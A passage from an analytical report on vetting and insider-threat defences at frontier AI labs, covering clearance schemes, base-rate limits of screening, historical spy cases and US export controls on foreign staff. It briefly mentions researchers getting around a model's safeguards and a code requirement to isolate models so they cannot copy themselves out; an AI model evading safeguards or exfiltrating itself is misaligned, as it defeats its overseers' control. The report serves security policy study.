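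The check failed because it covered the wrong person. The identity belonged to a real American with a clean history, and the search confirmed that history. More searches of court records or credit files could not have shown that the person on the video call was somebody else.

North Korea has thousands of such workers, who earn money for the government by taking remote technology jobs under false names. They need helpers in the countries where they pretend to live. Christina Chapman kept employers' laptops running in her Arizona home so that overseas workers appeared to be in the United States. According to prosecutors, the scheme used 68 stolen identities, affected 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. In December 2025 Amazon said it had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants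 since April 2024.

Most of these workers seem to want the salary, but some also take data. In 2025 the US Justice Department described a scheme in which someone overseas accessed files, including export-controlled military technology, at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Technical interviews no longer do much to keep such workers out. Anthropic found in August 2025 that North Korean workers were using its model Claude to pass these interviews and then to do the work.

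The best defence is to do as much hiring and onboarding as possible in person, as the FBI advises. Someone can then compare the new employee's face with the passport and hand over the laptop at the office, instead of posting it to an address that could belong to someone like Chapman. Leading labs expect most researchers to come into an office, which makes this fraud difficult in those jobs. The greater danger is probably a remote contractor, such as someone hired through an agency to write or grade training examples.

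Meeting people in person does little to stop candidate placement, in which an adversary prepares its own agent for the job. Ana Montes applied to the Defense Intelligence Agency under her own name and with her own degrees, so the agency could have met her many times without learning that she worked for Cuba.

### Once the person has access

Martin and Mercer note that most known insiders became a threat after they joined, so a lab needs measures that continue after hiring. Their examples include confidential channels for reporting colleagues' worrying behaviour, and software that detects unusual activity or blocks sensitive data from leaving. A lab can also repeat the background check.

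They also warn about "privilege creep", in which staff collect permissions as they change jobs because nobody cancels the old ones. Consider an engineer who joins a lab to maintain its website and gets a light check. Three transfers later, she can read the training code and still has all her earlier access. Her file shows that she passed vetting, but the lab vetted her only for the website job.

The third group of measures, the foundations, determines whether anyone acts on what the other measures detect. Google's monitoring detected Ding uploading files, but the investigation that followed was too shallow.

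Martin and Mercer add that security measures can deter people by making them expect to get caught. Someone with a false degree or a secret employer may never apply to a lab known for careful checks. This benefit is hard to measure, because people who never apply don't appear in the lab's records.

### A private clearance system

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains what is probably the most detailed public scheme for vetting AI staff. It is a draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that wants labs to be capable of reaching SL5, the top of RAND's security scale, by 2028 or 2029. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed, though that doesn't mean they endorse all of it. No lab has to adopt the standard.

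The draft, published in March 2026, gives every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 to SenL-5. These levels apply to individual jobs within a lab that is aiming for SL5, which is one of RAND's levels for the protection of a whole lab. An employee with ordinary corporate access is at SenL-1, and a custodian of the model weights is at SenL-5. The lab reviews each position once a year and whenever its duties change significantly.

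| Level | Checks | Duties the person accepts |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Disclosure form, with rescreening every 18 months | Confidentiality agreement and acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form | The same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Also reporting foreign contacts and accepting limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Disclosure form, plus interviews with the person and references | Also giving notice of travel and acknowledging the two-person rule |
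| SenL-5 | The same as SenL-4, with rescreening every 13 months | Also following special rules for custodians and accepting restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure form is a "Private SF-86". The original SF-86 is the questionnaire the US government uses for security clearances. It runs to more than 100 pages and covers homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and criminal history. A lab would collect similar information and check it against sources a private company can legally use.

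A lab's version of the government's background check is weaker than the original, partly because a company can't search intelligence files. The penalty for lying is also smaller. An employee who lied to a lab would mainly risk losing the job, whereas lying on the government's form is a federal crime.

The duty to report foreign contacts also has a government model. Americans with access to classified information must report continuing relationships with foreign nationals that involve "affection, personal obligation or intimate contact", according to *Attention Security Managers and FSOs*, a summary of the rules by the law firm Crowell & Moring. They also need advance approval for private trips abroad. The task force's draft requires only notice of travel, and only from SenL-4 upwards. It leaves the full list of duties to a separate document.

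RAND explains that government agencies decide whether someone is suitable for a job separately from whether they may see classified information. The sensitivity levels would let labs make a similar distinction. A lab could hire a researcher at SenL-3 and decide about SenL-5 later, when it knew the person better. The draft also allows provisional access while a check is under way, provided the lab adds other safeguards.

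Only people at SenL-5, the top level, may also enter the most protected areas without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Any operation on the weights needs approval from two people, at least one of them at SenL-5. Thiergart and colleagues consider this rule especially important because private vetting has limited power against sophisticated adversaries.

Rescreening every 13 to 18 months is much more frequent than the US government's traditional practice, which was every five or ten years for most clearances before the government moved to continuous vetting. If people become threats at random times, the average wait until the next check is nine months at SenL-1 and six and a half at SenL-5. The lab must also rescreen anyone who moves to a more sensitive job or whose behaviour sets off an alert. For a company of 5,000 people, even the 18-month cycle means more than 3,300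 checks a year, or about 13 every working day.

Google took about nineteen months to uncover Ding's copying, so under this scheme he would have faced at least one repeat check during that time. He would have been unlikely to mention his Chinese company on the form, so the check would have helped only if someone had searched for the company independently.

The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), updated on 4 June, is still version 0.1, but its screening rule has changed. The new wording, in the task force's *Personnel Screening*, lets a lab either partner with the government, which would investigate staff and decide who qualifies, or use the sensitivity levels on its own. The task force thinks a partnership would give the strongest assurance, though it might require a new law. The private option keeps the intervals of 18 and 13 months.

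The revised rule no longer mentions the private SF-86 or interviews, although the SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* still lists interviews at the top two levels. The task force now calls vetting at the highest levels "an active area of research". Its *Open Questions* include whether private vetting can ever be enough for SL5, and how a lab could screen people who aren't US citizens to an equivalent standard.

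### What RAND adds at each level

RAND's report on algorithmic insights recommends more personnel measures against stronger attackers. At level 1, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add only confidentiality agreements that explicitly cover insights. At level 2, they add security training, protection for people who report concerns, and a formal procedure for departures. Under that procedure, the lab promptly ends the leaver's access, takes back devices, confirms that no data remain in personal accounts, and reminds them what they have promised to keep secret.

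New-hire screening starts at level 3, the level meant to stop lone insiders. It applies to roles such as security staff and researchers who work closely with insights, and the lab can use commercial or government screening services. The lab also inspects staff desks and devices at random. Software tracks how each person normally uses the lab's systems and raises an alert when the pattern changes.

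At Level 4, staff with the most sensitive access must disclose any relationship that could create a conflict of interest or expose them to coercion. They need approval for international travel, and the lab reviews their papers, blog posts and social media profiles when these might touch on sensitive work. They may have to open their bags when they leave a secure area. A security team combines records of when people enter the building, where they travel, whom they meet and what they write in messages to look for anything out of character.

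At level 5, access to certain insights requires a security clearance or an equivalent check. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that everyone with this access should fall under one country's clearance system, and that the lab should not routinely share the insights with foreign staff. The lab can ban some trips, and may require people to live on or beside the site, where it can protect them and limit unsupervised contact with outsiders. Los Alamos was a closed site of this kind during the Second World War, but Klaus Fuchs, who lived there, still drove to Santa Fe to meet his Soviet courier.

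The two schemes differ most on ordinary employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would screen new hires in relevant roles, while Thiergart and colleagues want a disclosure form from everyone. Screening only the sensitive roles is cheaper and less intrusive. But the allegations about the recorder at OpenAI, if true, are a reason to run at least a basic check on anyone with building access.

### What labs have to do

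*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the most explicit duty to vet staff, among security measures that can help a company comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter containing these measures applies only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, has summarised the chapter's four requirements on insider threats. One is for "background checks on employees and contractors" who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to a model's parameters (its weights) or to the systems that control that access. The others cover training staff to recognise insider threats, isolating models so that they can't copy themselves out, and checking training data for tampering.

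The code doesn't specify what a background check must include, so a quick search of court records might count. It also ties the duty to weight access, so a lab could apparently skip the check for a researcher who knows its best training methods but can't access the weights.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. But the AI Act is binding and requires adequate cybersecurity for these models, so a company that doesn't sign the code has to satisfy the regulator another way.

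American law is less specific. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) describes a section of the 2026 defence act, which became law on 18 December 2025, that requires the Defense Department to develop a security framework for AI. Apollo Research (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, notes that the framework must address "insider threat risks". Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* explains that it will cover the weights of AI systems the department acquires and the methods used to develop them. The department will write the requirements into its rules for contractors, so a lab that sells to the military could face binding duties. The department will decide what those duties are, and has to weigh their costs against their benefits.

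A proposed amendment on the House Rules Committee's website calls for guidance to AI contractors that would "address personnel vetting", with recommendations based on how sensitive a person's access is. But it provides that nothing in the amendment "shall be construed to require" a contractor to adopt any measure in the guidance.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering, including by insiders, but it doesn't require them to vet anyone. In September 2026, AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord. Minimum standards for internal controls are due under it by the end of January 2027, and it isn't yet clear whether they will include background checks.

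*AI Security Priorities* calls for governments and labs to develop vetting suited to sensitive AI work, but does not rank it among its ten most important priorities, which include better sharing of threat information and tamper-proof hardware for model weights.

### What labs disclose about their own checks

Leading labs check applicants but publish very little about how. OpenAI states in its job advertisements that it conducts background checks "in accordance with applicable law" and considers applicants with criminal records. OpenAI and Anthropic also hold certificates under ISO 27001, an international security standard that calls for checks before people join and continuing checks afterwards. The certificates make it likely that both companies have a screening process, but an outsider can't learn from them whether it involves an hour's search of court records or a week of interviews.

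In June 2024 the Financial Times reported that Google and OpenAI had tightened their vetting of staff and applicants because of concerns about Chinese espionage. The labs do not appear to have published the details, such as which jobs get a deeper check, how often they repeat it, or how many people fail.

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House on AI safety. They promised to limit access to unreleased model weights to people whose jobs require it and to establish "a robust insider threat detection program". They did not promise to vet those people. The labs' safety frameworks also tend to describe the attackers they are meant to stop and leave out the checks on staff. Google DeepMind's framework, for instance, uses RAND's scale to recommend security levels for models with dangerous capabilities.

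Labs have some reason for this silence, since an adversary preparing a candidate would like to know exactly what a lab looks for. But a lab could say what share of its staff it rescreens each year without helping anyone evade the checks. OpenAI has described in fair detail how it found the recorder in its conference room, but the public record contains much less about what OpenAI checked when it hired the engineer now accused of planting the recorder.

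## How often does vetting catch the right person?

Even an accurate check on a lab's staff will mostly flag honest people, because so few employees betray their employer. Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff, five of whom will become malicious insiders (a base rate of 0.1%). The lab uses a test that catches 80% of such people and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The test catches four of the five insiders, but it also flags about 250 of the other 4,995 staff. Only 1.6% of the roughly 254 people flagged are malicious insiders.

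If b is the base rate, d the share of malicious insiders the test catches and f the share of honest people it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged person is a malicious insider is

db / (db + f(1 − b))

When b is tiny, false alarms make up nearly all of the denominator. A better test therefore has to raise fewer false alarms, and catching more insiders barely helps.

| Test | Malicious insiders caught | Honest staff flagged | Chance that a flagged person is malicious |
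|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 5% | 4 | 250 | 1.6% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 5% | 5 | 250 | 2% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 1% | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 4 | 5 | 44% |

No vetting method has shown accuracy close to that in the last row. Martin and Mercer write that specialists are still struggling to find reliable signs that a person is becoming a threat.

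If a lab tested only a short access list, such as 50 people who can read the weights, the first test in the table would flag two or three, few enough for a security team to investigate each one properly. But a flag would be no more reliable than before if people on the list are as likely to be malicious as anyone else. Most such lists would contain no malicious insider, and every flag on those lists would be false. If adversaries target people on the list and raise the base rate there to 1%, a flagged person has a 14% chance of being malicious.

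The base rate could also be far lower than 0.1%. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, an article that draws on PERSEREC's research, compares just over 200 convicted American spies since the Second World War with more than 20 million people who held clearances, or about one in 100,000. At that rate, the same test would flag roughly 6,000 loyal people for each spy it caught. Convictions leave out spies who were never convicted, but even if there were ten times as many spies, the test would still flag about 600 loyal people for each one it caught.

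### The 2003 polygraph study

The polygraph, or lie detector, records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions. Some US agencies use it to screen staff who do secret work. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence for this practice, using 57 studies to estimate the test's accuracy.

All 57 studies concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes staged by the researchers, so an examiner could ask whether someone took a particular file home yesterday. In security screening, the examiner doesn't know what the person might have done and has to ask something like "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" A loyal employee may remember a careless remark at dinner and react to the question. The committee concluded that the polygraph detects lies about specific incidents "well above chance,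 though well below perfection", and that it almost certainly does worse in screening.

It then gave a hypothetical example in which 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, take a polygraph test that is more accurate than the evidence gave reason to expect. Examiners can choose how suspicious a response must be before someone fails.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Spies who pass |
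|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Lenient | 2 | 39 | 8 |

At the strict setting, 1,606 people fail and about one in 200 of them is a spy. At the lenient setting, only 41 people fail, but eight of the ten spies keep their access. The committee called this an unacceptable choice and judged the polygraph's accuracy "insufficient to justify reliance on its use in employee security screening".

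Doctors also screen for rare conditions with imperfect tests, but they can usually follow a positive result with a better test. There is no such test to follow a polygraph. In the example of 5,000 staff, an equally accurate, independent second test would cut the 254 suspects to about 16, three of them malicious. But vetting checks are seldom independent. Large debts, for example, may make an innocent person look risky in a credit report, an interview and a polygraph. The committee found no serious research on combining screening methods.

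The National Research Council was even more sceptical about testing applicants, because an examiner has to infer future behaviour from past behaviour of a different kind. It found no plausible theory linking, for example, past drug use to later disclosure of secrets. Parts of an ordinary background check depend on the same inference.

Congress told the Energy Department, which runs America's nuclear weapons laboratories, to revise its polygraph programme in light of the study. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed options ranging from expanding polygraph screening to abolishing it. A 1988 law bars most private employers in America, including most AI labs, from using lie detectors to screen staff.

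### Ames, Hanssen and Montes

The CIA checked Aldrich Ames several times. In February 1983, two years before he began spying, a routine background investigation described him as a social drinker who could get a bit too enthusiastic. It missed how serious his drinking was. According to a 1994 Senate Intelligence Committee report, his supervisor in Mexico City had recommended assessing him for alcohol abuse, but his next managers never heard about it. They put him in charge of a branch with access to the CIA's operations against Soviet intelligence officers.

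Ames's money troubles came after that check. He took on more than $33,000 of debt when he separated from his wife that October, and he told the Senate Intelligence Committee's chairman that he first thought about espionage over a year later.

In May 1986, a year after his first sale to the Soviets, Ames took a polygraph test. He reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign intelligence service had tried to recruit him. Ames said he was about to move to Rome and worried that one might try there. The examiner accepted this explanation, repeated the questions and passed him. When the FBI read the charts in 1993, it also saw signs of deception in his answers about disclosing secrets. By then he had passed a second test, in 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Spy Suspect Eluded CIA Safeguards*.

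Ames also explained his money by claiming that his second wife came from a rich Colombian family. The CIA's 1984 investigation of her had helped make this believable, because some of her friends said that her family was wealthy and nobody checked the family's finances in Colombia.

In 1988 the CIA's search for the source of its losses led to a different employee, who spent more than his salary and had trouble with polygraph tests. The only investigator on the case established after a year that the money came from a spouse's inheritance, but the CIA still moved the employee away from sensitive operations. The investigator was also looking for a spy in another office, where he reviewed 90 people and narrowed them to ten suspects. He reported that there were "so many problem personalities" that no one stood out.

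In November 1989 a colleague who knew that Ames's wife was not rich reported that the couple were living beyond their means. The investigator soon found three large cash transactions and no record of a mortgage on their house. He then left for a two-month training course, nobody took over, and his superiors gave him other leads when he returned. A joint CIA and FBI inquiry began in 1991. Ames was at the top of its list of 29 employees, but investigators waited ten months to ask for financial records, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported. In 1992 a CIA officer, Sandy Grimes, noticed that Ames had made large bank deposits just after lunches with a Soviet diplomat. The FBI arrested him in February 1994.

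Robert Hanssen faced few checks at the FBI. He spied on and off from 1979 until February 2001, two months before his mandatory retirement, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003). He never took a polygraph in his 25 years there, Deseret News' *FBI faulted for not detecting spy earlier* reported. The Inspector General found that the FBI did not review employees' finances either, and that Hanssen's only repeat background investigation was not thorough. Bunn and Sagan describe how he searched the FBI's database for his name, which let him watch for signs of an investigation.

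The FBI spent years investigating the wrong man, CIA officer Brian Kelley. In 2000 it bought a file on the unidentified spy from a former Russian intelligence officer. Agents recognised Hanssen's voice on a recording in the file and found his fingerprints on a bag that came with it.

According to *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, all but one of the about 200 convicted spies in PERSEREC's research appear to have joined the government without malicious intentions. The exception is Ana Montes, so a test at hiring that detected every hostile applicant would have caught only her. This count somewhat understates what vetting at hiring can do, because it leaves out applicants whom screening turned away, such as Glenn Duffie Shriver.

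A prepared agent like Montes is also the hardest to detect, because the adversary can coach them. A test that catches 80% of ordinary liars may catch very few coached agents. Montes passed a polygraph in 1994 after the Cubans taught her how to beat it. Two years later, a colleague reported his unease about her. Scott Carmichael, a security investigator at her agency, interviewed her and closed the matter. In 2000 he learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent who had travelled to the US base at Guantánamo Bay, and he found Montes's name among the agency staff who had visited the base.

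A colleague's tip, a purchased file and an intelligence lead exposed these three spies, none of whom had failed a scheduled check. An AI lab has no sources inside foreign intelligence services, so it would have to rely on its own staff to notice something wrong or on a government to warn it.

### Continuous vetting and monitoring

Some convicted spies said they had treated the five years between reinvestigations as an opportunity and planned to leave before the next one. Continuous vetting has since replaced this schedule, and computers now regularly search records of arrests, finances and travel. This can cut the time it takes to notice an event from years to days, but only if the event leaves a record.

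An automatic alert could have drawn attention to Ames four years before his colleague did. One of the three cash transactions was a $13,000 deposit in 1985, the year he started spying, and his bank reported it to the Treasury. A private lab can't see such bank reports. It would also find wealth harder to interpret, because an engineer with valuable shares has an innocent reason to buy an expensive house.

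There is little public evidence of how many malicious insiders continuous vetting has caught or how many innocent people it has flagged. The Defense Department had enrolled its cleared staff in continuous vetting in 2021, but this did not stop Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman who posted classified documents online until his arrest in April 2023. His supervisors had noticed him looking at intelligence he didn't need, and an Air Force investigation found that some of them deliberately withheld the full details from security officials.

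Behavioural monitoring looks for departures from a person's normal pattern at work. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025) describes systems for nuclear sites that cover movement, building access, network activity and messages. Such a system should flag an engineer who normally opens 20 files a day and then copies 2,000 at midnight, but it may miss one who copies five extra files a day for a year, because the extra copying may become part of her normal pattern.

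Because monitoring runs every day, even rare errors add up. A system that wrongly flags one person in a thousand each day would produce five false alarms a day at a lab of 5,000, or about 1,250 in a working year. Many real departures from routine also have innocent explanations. Someone who opens files outside their job may be planning a theft, or may be trying to understand a colleague's work, which AI researchers often have reason to do.

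Some thefts don't involve the systems that a lab monitors. In a PERSEREC study of people who removed sensitive material, 73% did not use technology to get it out. Most commonly they hid it in a bag or their clothes, and eleven people memorised it. AI labs keep much less on paper, so copying by computer is probably more common there.

Developers also struggle to measure how well their systems work. According to Baweja and colleagues, there are so few known insider cases that developers have to use substitute measures that may not reflect real-world performance. One common substitute is synthetic data, or computer-generated records of imaginary employees. Carnegie Mellon's CERT programme produced the best-known collection, and one widely used version has 1,000 employees, 70 of whom are malicious.

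That base rate of 7% makes a test look much better than it would in practice. On this data, the test that catches 80% of insiders and wrongly flags 5% of honest people would flag 56 insiders and about 47 honest people, so more than half of its flags would be right. At a lab where one person in a thousand is malicious, 1.6% of its flags would be right.

The imaginary insiders also follow scripts. In one, an employee who has never worked late or used a memory stick starts doing both, uploads files to WikiLeaks and leaves the company. A program can learn to recognise this script and still miss someone like Linwei Ding, who pasted text into a notes application. A later version of the data is more realistic, with 4,000 employees and only five insiders, but each one caught or missed changes the measured detection rate by 20 percentage points.

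### Why people ignore warning signs

Colleagues often notice what a formal check misses. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, in which 97% had already behaved in ways that worried supervisors or coworkers. Neither that study nor Shaw and Sellers's research included honest people who behaved the same way. If a lab of 5,000 has five malicious employees, and a tenth of the honest staff also behave in worrying ways, about 500 honest people will show the same warning signs. A manager who ignores a sign will then be right about 99 times out of 100, and may become used to ignoring them.

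Guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee seem to have learned to discount alarms. A new detection system gave ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras for checking them had been broken for months. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences and hammered on the wall of a building that held enough uranium for thousands of bombs. Guards inside heard the hammering and assumed it was construction work.

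People also have personal reasons to stay silent. Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, spent years defending suicide bombing to his colleagues before he shot 13 people dead at Fort Hood in 2009. Removing him would have been slow and tiresome, the Army was short of psychiatrists, and he was about to transfer to another base. His superiors wrote positive reviews. When an FBI-led team looked into his emails to a suspected terrorist, it read the reviews and did not interview anyone who worked with him. A lab that asks for a reference can likewise get a positive one from a former manager who is glad to see the applicant go.

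Bunn and Sagan warn against relying on screening, because a trustworthy person can still be coerced. The Northern Bank in Belfast required two managers to open its vault, but in 2004 thieves kidnapped the families of two managers and stole £26 million. No background check could have predicted that. Bunn and Sagan also advise organisations to examine what employees gain or lose by reporting a concern, and to test whether reports lead to action.

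A test can also identify an unsuitable person but fail to prevent harm, because it comes too late or the employer responds badly. The CIA hired Edward Lee Howard in 1981 and told him about its operations in the Soviet Union to prepare him for a job in Moscow. In 1983, after he had learned these secrets, he made damaging admissions during a polygraph test, and the agency abruptly fired him. He grew bitter and is believed to have met the KGB in January 1985.

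### Why vet at all?

A check can deter people from spying even when it is bad at detecting spies. Ames later said he might not have started spying if he had known he would face a polygraph the following year. The National Research Council thought that polygraph screening probably did deter some people and draw out some confessions, but that this depends on what people believe about the test. It found no evidence that a real polygraph produces more confessions than a fake one that people think is real. The effect may therefore fade as people learn how weak the test is.

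Vetting also works much better for checking facts than for predicting betrayal. Suppose 2% of applicants invent a degree, and a call to the university exposes 95% of them while wrongly contradicting one honest applicant in a thousand. About 95% of the people flagged will have lied. The share is this high because inventing a degree is more common than betrayal and the call is more accurate than a test of loyalty. The lab can also reject someone for the lie without guessing what they might do later.

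A lab can benefit from learning about an employee's debt or threatened relative without predicting who would give in to blackmail. If it finds 20 employees with serious debts and helps them all, a recruiter can no longer exploit those debts, even if 19 of the employees would never have sold anything.

The strongest argument for vetting is that it lowers the risk among the people who pass. In the example of 5,000 staff, 4,746 people pass and one of them is malicious, so someone who passes is about a fifth as likely to be malicious as an employee chosen at random. If the lab picks 50 people from this group to work with its weights, it can expect 0.01 malicious insiders among them instead of 0.05. The 250 honest people the test flags could keep their jobs and lose only the chance to work with the weights.

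Some of those 250 would reasonably resent this. The National Research Council advised agencies to treat a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate further. The fivefold improvement depends on an accuracy that no vetting method has demonstrated, and it would shrink for agents who had trained to pass. The committee also worried that organisations would trust the results too much and relax their other precautions. If the lab drops its two-person rule because everyone with access has passed, a malicious insider who also passed can copy the weights alone.

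## Should foreign staff be vetted differently, and should the state do the vetting?

A lab can check an applicant's nationality far more easily than their loyalty. Some American politicians and investors therefore want to keep citizens of rival states, above all China, away from sensitive technology. Others want labs to judge each person by their ties abroad, or to ask the government to decide whom to trust. The choice matters a great deal to American labs because many of their researchers come from other countries.

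### Who works in American AI

In July 2023, roughly 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to a CSET estimate cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. As worded, this category is broad enough to include an American with a doctorate from Oxford and a researcher from Beijing who became a US citizen decades ago.

According to Just Security, the think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences took their first degrees in China, up from 29% five years earlier. MacroPolo's earlier analysis, based on NeurIPS 2022, gave the same 38% for a narrower group, the top researchers at American institutions, so the newer figure may describe that group instead. Either way, someone with a first degree from China may not be a Chinese citizen today.

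Labs don't publish the nationalities of their staff. In April 2026 Katrina Mulligan, who works on national security at OpenAI, estimated that a significant number of the company's employees were not US citizens, and said some were Chinese. She called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and wanted a faster route to citizenship for them, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). The first 11 hires Meta announced for its superintelligence lab in 2025 were all immigrants, and seven came from China.

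### Two signals in one week

In early June 2026 the US government offered to help labs vet their staff. A week later it stopped one lab's foreign employees from using the lab's newest models.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies until 3 October to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced AI. The help may include sharing intelligence about threats, joint exercises and "assisting with personnel vetting". The memorandum doesn't specify what that assistance would involve, and no company has to accept it.

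On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, used Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, which it had released three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was for general use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. The German broadcaster DW cited a New York Times report that the order could even have cut off staff in Canada or Britain.

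Nobody had accused those employees of anything. The government acted because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). But the Commerce Department responded with export controls, which depend on who counts as foreign. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

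On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the terms, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and access returned the next day.

Lawyers had not expected the department to claim this power. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. The law firm found no precedent for applying the order's grounds to every foreign person, regardless of country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Just Security warns that the settlement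 covered only those two models, so the government could impose a similar order on another lab.

The government has since signalled that it is more open to foreign talent. In August a White House science strategy called for "attracting and retaining top-tier global talent" in fields important to national security. Graham (2026), in *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*, contrasts this with the previous year's National Security Strategy, which said that global talent "undercuts American workers".

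In October the FBI arrested a Saudi engineer accused of planting a recorder at OpenAI. Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons maker Anduril, and the investor Shaun Maguire renewed their calls for the industry to focus on hiring US citizens. According to Slashdot's extract from the Post, some OpenAI employees also discussed whether the Trump administration would press the company not to hire foreigners.

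*NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency announced in December that it was working with labs against foreign intelligence services that target "their models, research, and people". The agency's statement didn't mention vetting, and neither the government nor the labs appear to have said publicly whether anyone has accepted the offer made in June.

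### Deemed exports and technology control plans

The June order relied partly on an old rule about "deemed exports". Under US law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. If an engineer in San Francisco shows a Chinese colleague controlled source code, the law treats this as the company exporting the code to China.

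US citizens, permanent residents and recognised refugees don't count as foreign persons. For everyone else, the Commerce Department looks at the most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while the State Department's stricter rules on military technology consider every citizenship a person has ever held. The Commerce Department would treat a Chinese researcher who became a Canadian citizen as Canadian, but the State Department would also consider their Chinese citizenship.

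These definitions are better suited to trade law than to finding insiders. The engineer arrested at OpenAI had been a permanent resident since 2020, so an order limited to foreign persons, so defined, would not have applied to him.

Most of what an AI researcher knows isn't on a control list, but Just Security argues that a model's answers can sometimes be controlled technology. Someone who tests whether an unreleased model can help design a weapon might receive information that the law forbids the lab to show them. Access to the model can therefore be a legal problem even when the model itself isn't controlled.

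Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have managed deemed exports for decades with technology control plans, which set out who may see which controlled technology and under what conditions. In its guidance, the Commerce Department asks for management commitment, physical and information security, staff screening, training and regular self-assessment. An aircraft maker, for example, might keep its controlled drawings on a separate server, give only certain employees a login and record each time they open a file.

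An AI lab would have to adapt this, because a model can generate controlled information that never existed as a file. Just Security recommends logging what staff ask internal models and what the models answer. The log would also help a security team investigate a suspected insider, but it would reveal a lot about how honest staff work.

If a job still requires controlled technology, the lab has to apply for a licence for that individual employee. Officials check the employee's CV for signs that they might pass the technology on, and the lab must keep the employee away from the controlled work until the licence is granted. Some exceptions cover nationals of partner countries, but there is no comparable exception for Chinese nationals, and the policy under the military rules is to refuse licences for them altogether. Just Security therefore expects labs to keep some employees out of work designed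 to draw weapons information from a model, but not to bar them from using models generally.

### Judging ties instead of nationality

Suppose a lab is considering two engineers. One is a Chinese citizen who left China at 17 and hasn't been back, and whose parents now live in Vancouver. The other is an American who flies to Shenzhen four times a year to advise a start-up that pays him a monthly fee. A rule based on nationality would exclude the first engineer but not the second, although the second has more to gain from passing on the lab's secrets.

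State Department rules already offer an alternative. They allow some foreign companies to share American military technology with employees from third countries if the company screens them for "substantive contacts" with restricted states. Such contacts include regular travel, continuing contact with a state's agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. An article in Just Security proposes that labs use a similar test and match its depth to the harm each person's access could cause.

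| Access | Suggested check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status, and a search of government lists of restricted people |
| Querying unreleased models, or testing them for dangerous abilities | Also a review of substantive contacts |
| Moving raw weights, or disabling safeguards | Also a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and the standards the government uses for clearances |

The SL5 Task Force's sensitivity levels follow the same principle. They put the heaviest checks on a few dozen or a few hundred people, instead of on everyone with a foreign passport.

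But this test is less neutral than it sounds. Someone who phones their mother in Wuhan every Sunday has continuing contact with a Chinese national. A lab that disqualifies people for such contact will exclude nearly everyone who grew up in China, including many US citizens. The government's clearance guidelines let officials weigh foreign relationships against a person's ties to the United States, which is fairer than a fixed rule, but the outcome depends heavily on who is judging.

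A review of foreign ties also relies largely on what people disclose, and nobody has published its false alarm rate. Such a review might have caught Linwei Ding in 2023, but probably not in 2019, when he joined Google. A check based only on his nationality would have given the same result in both years.

### What the law allows

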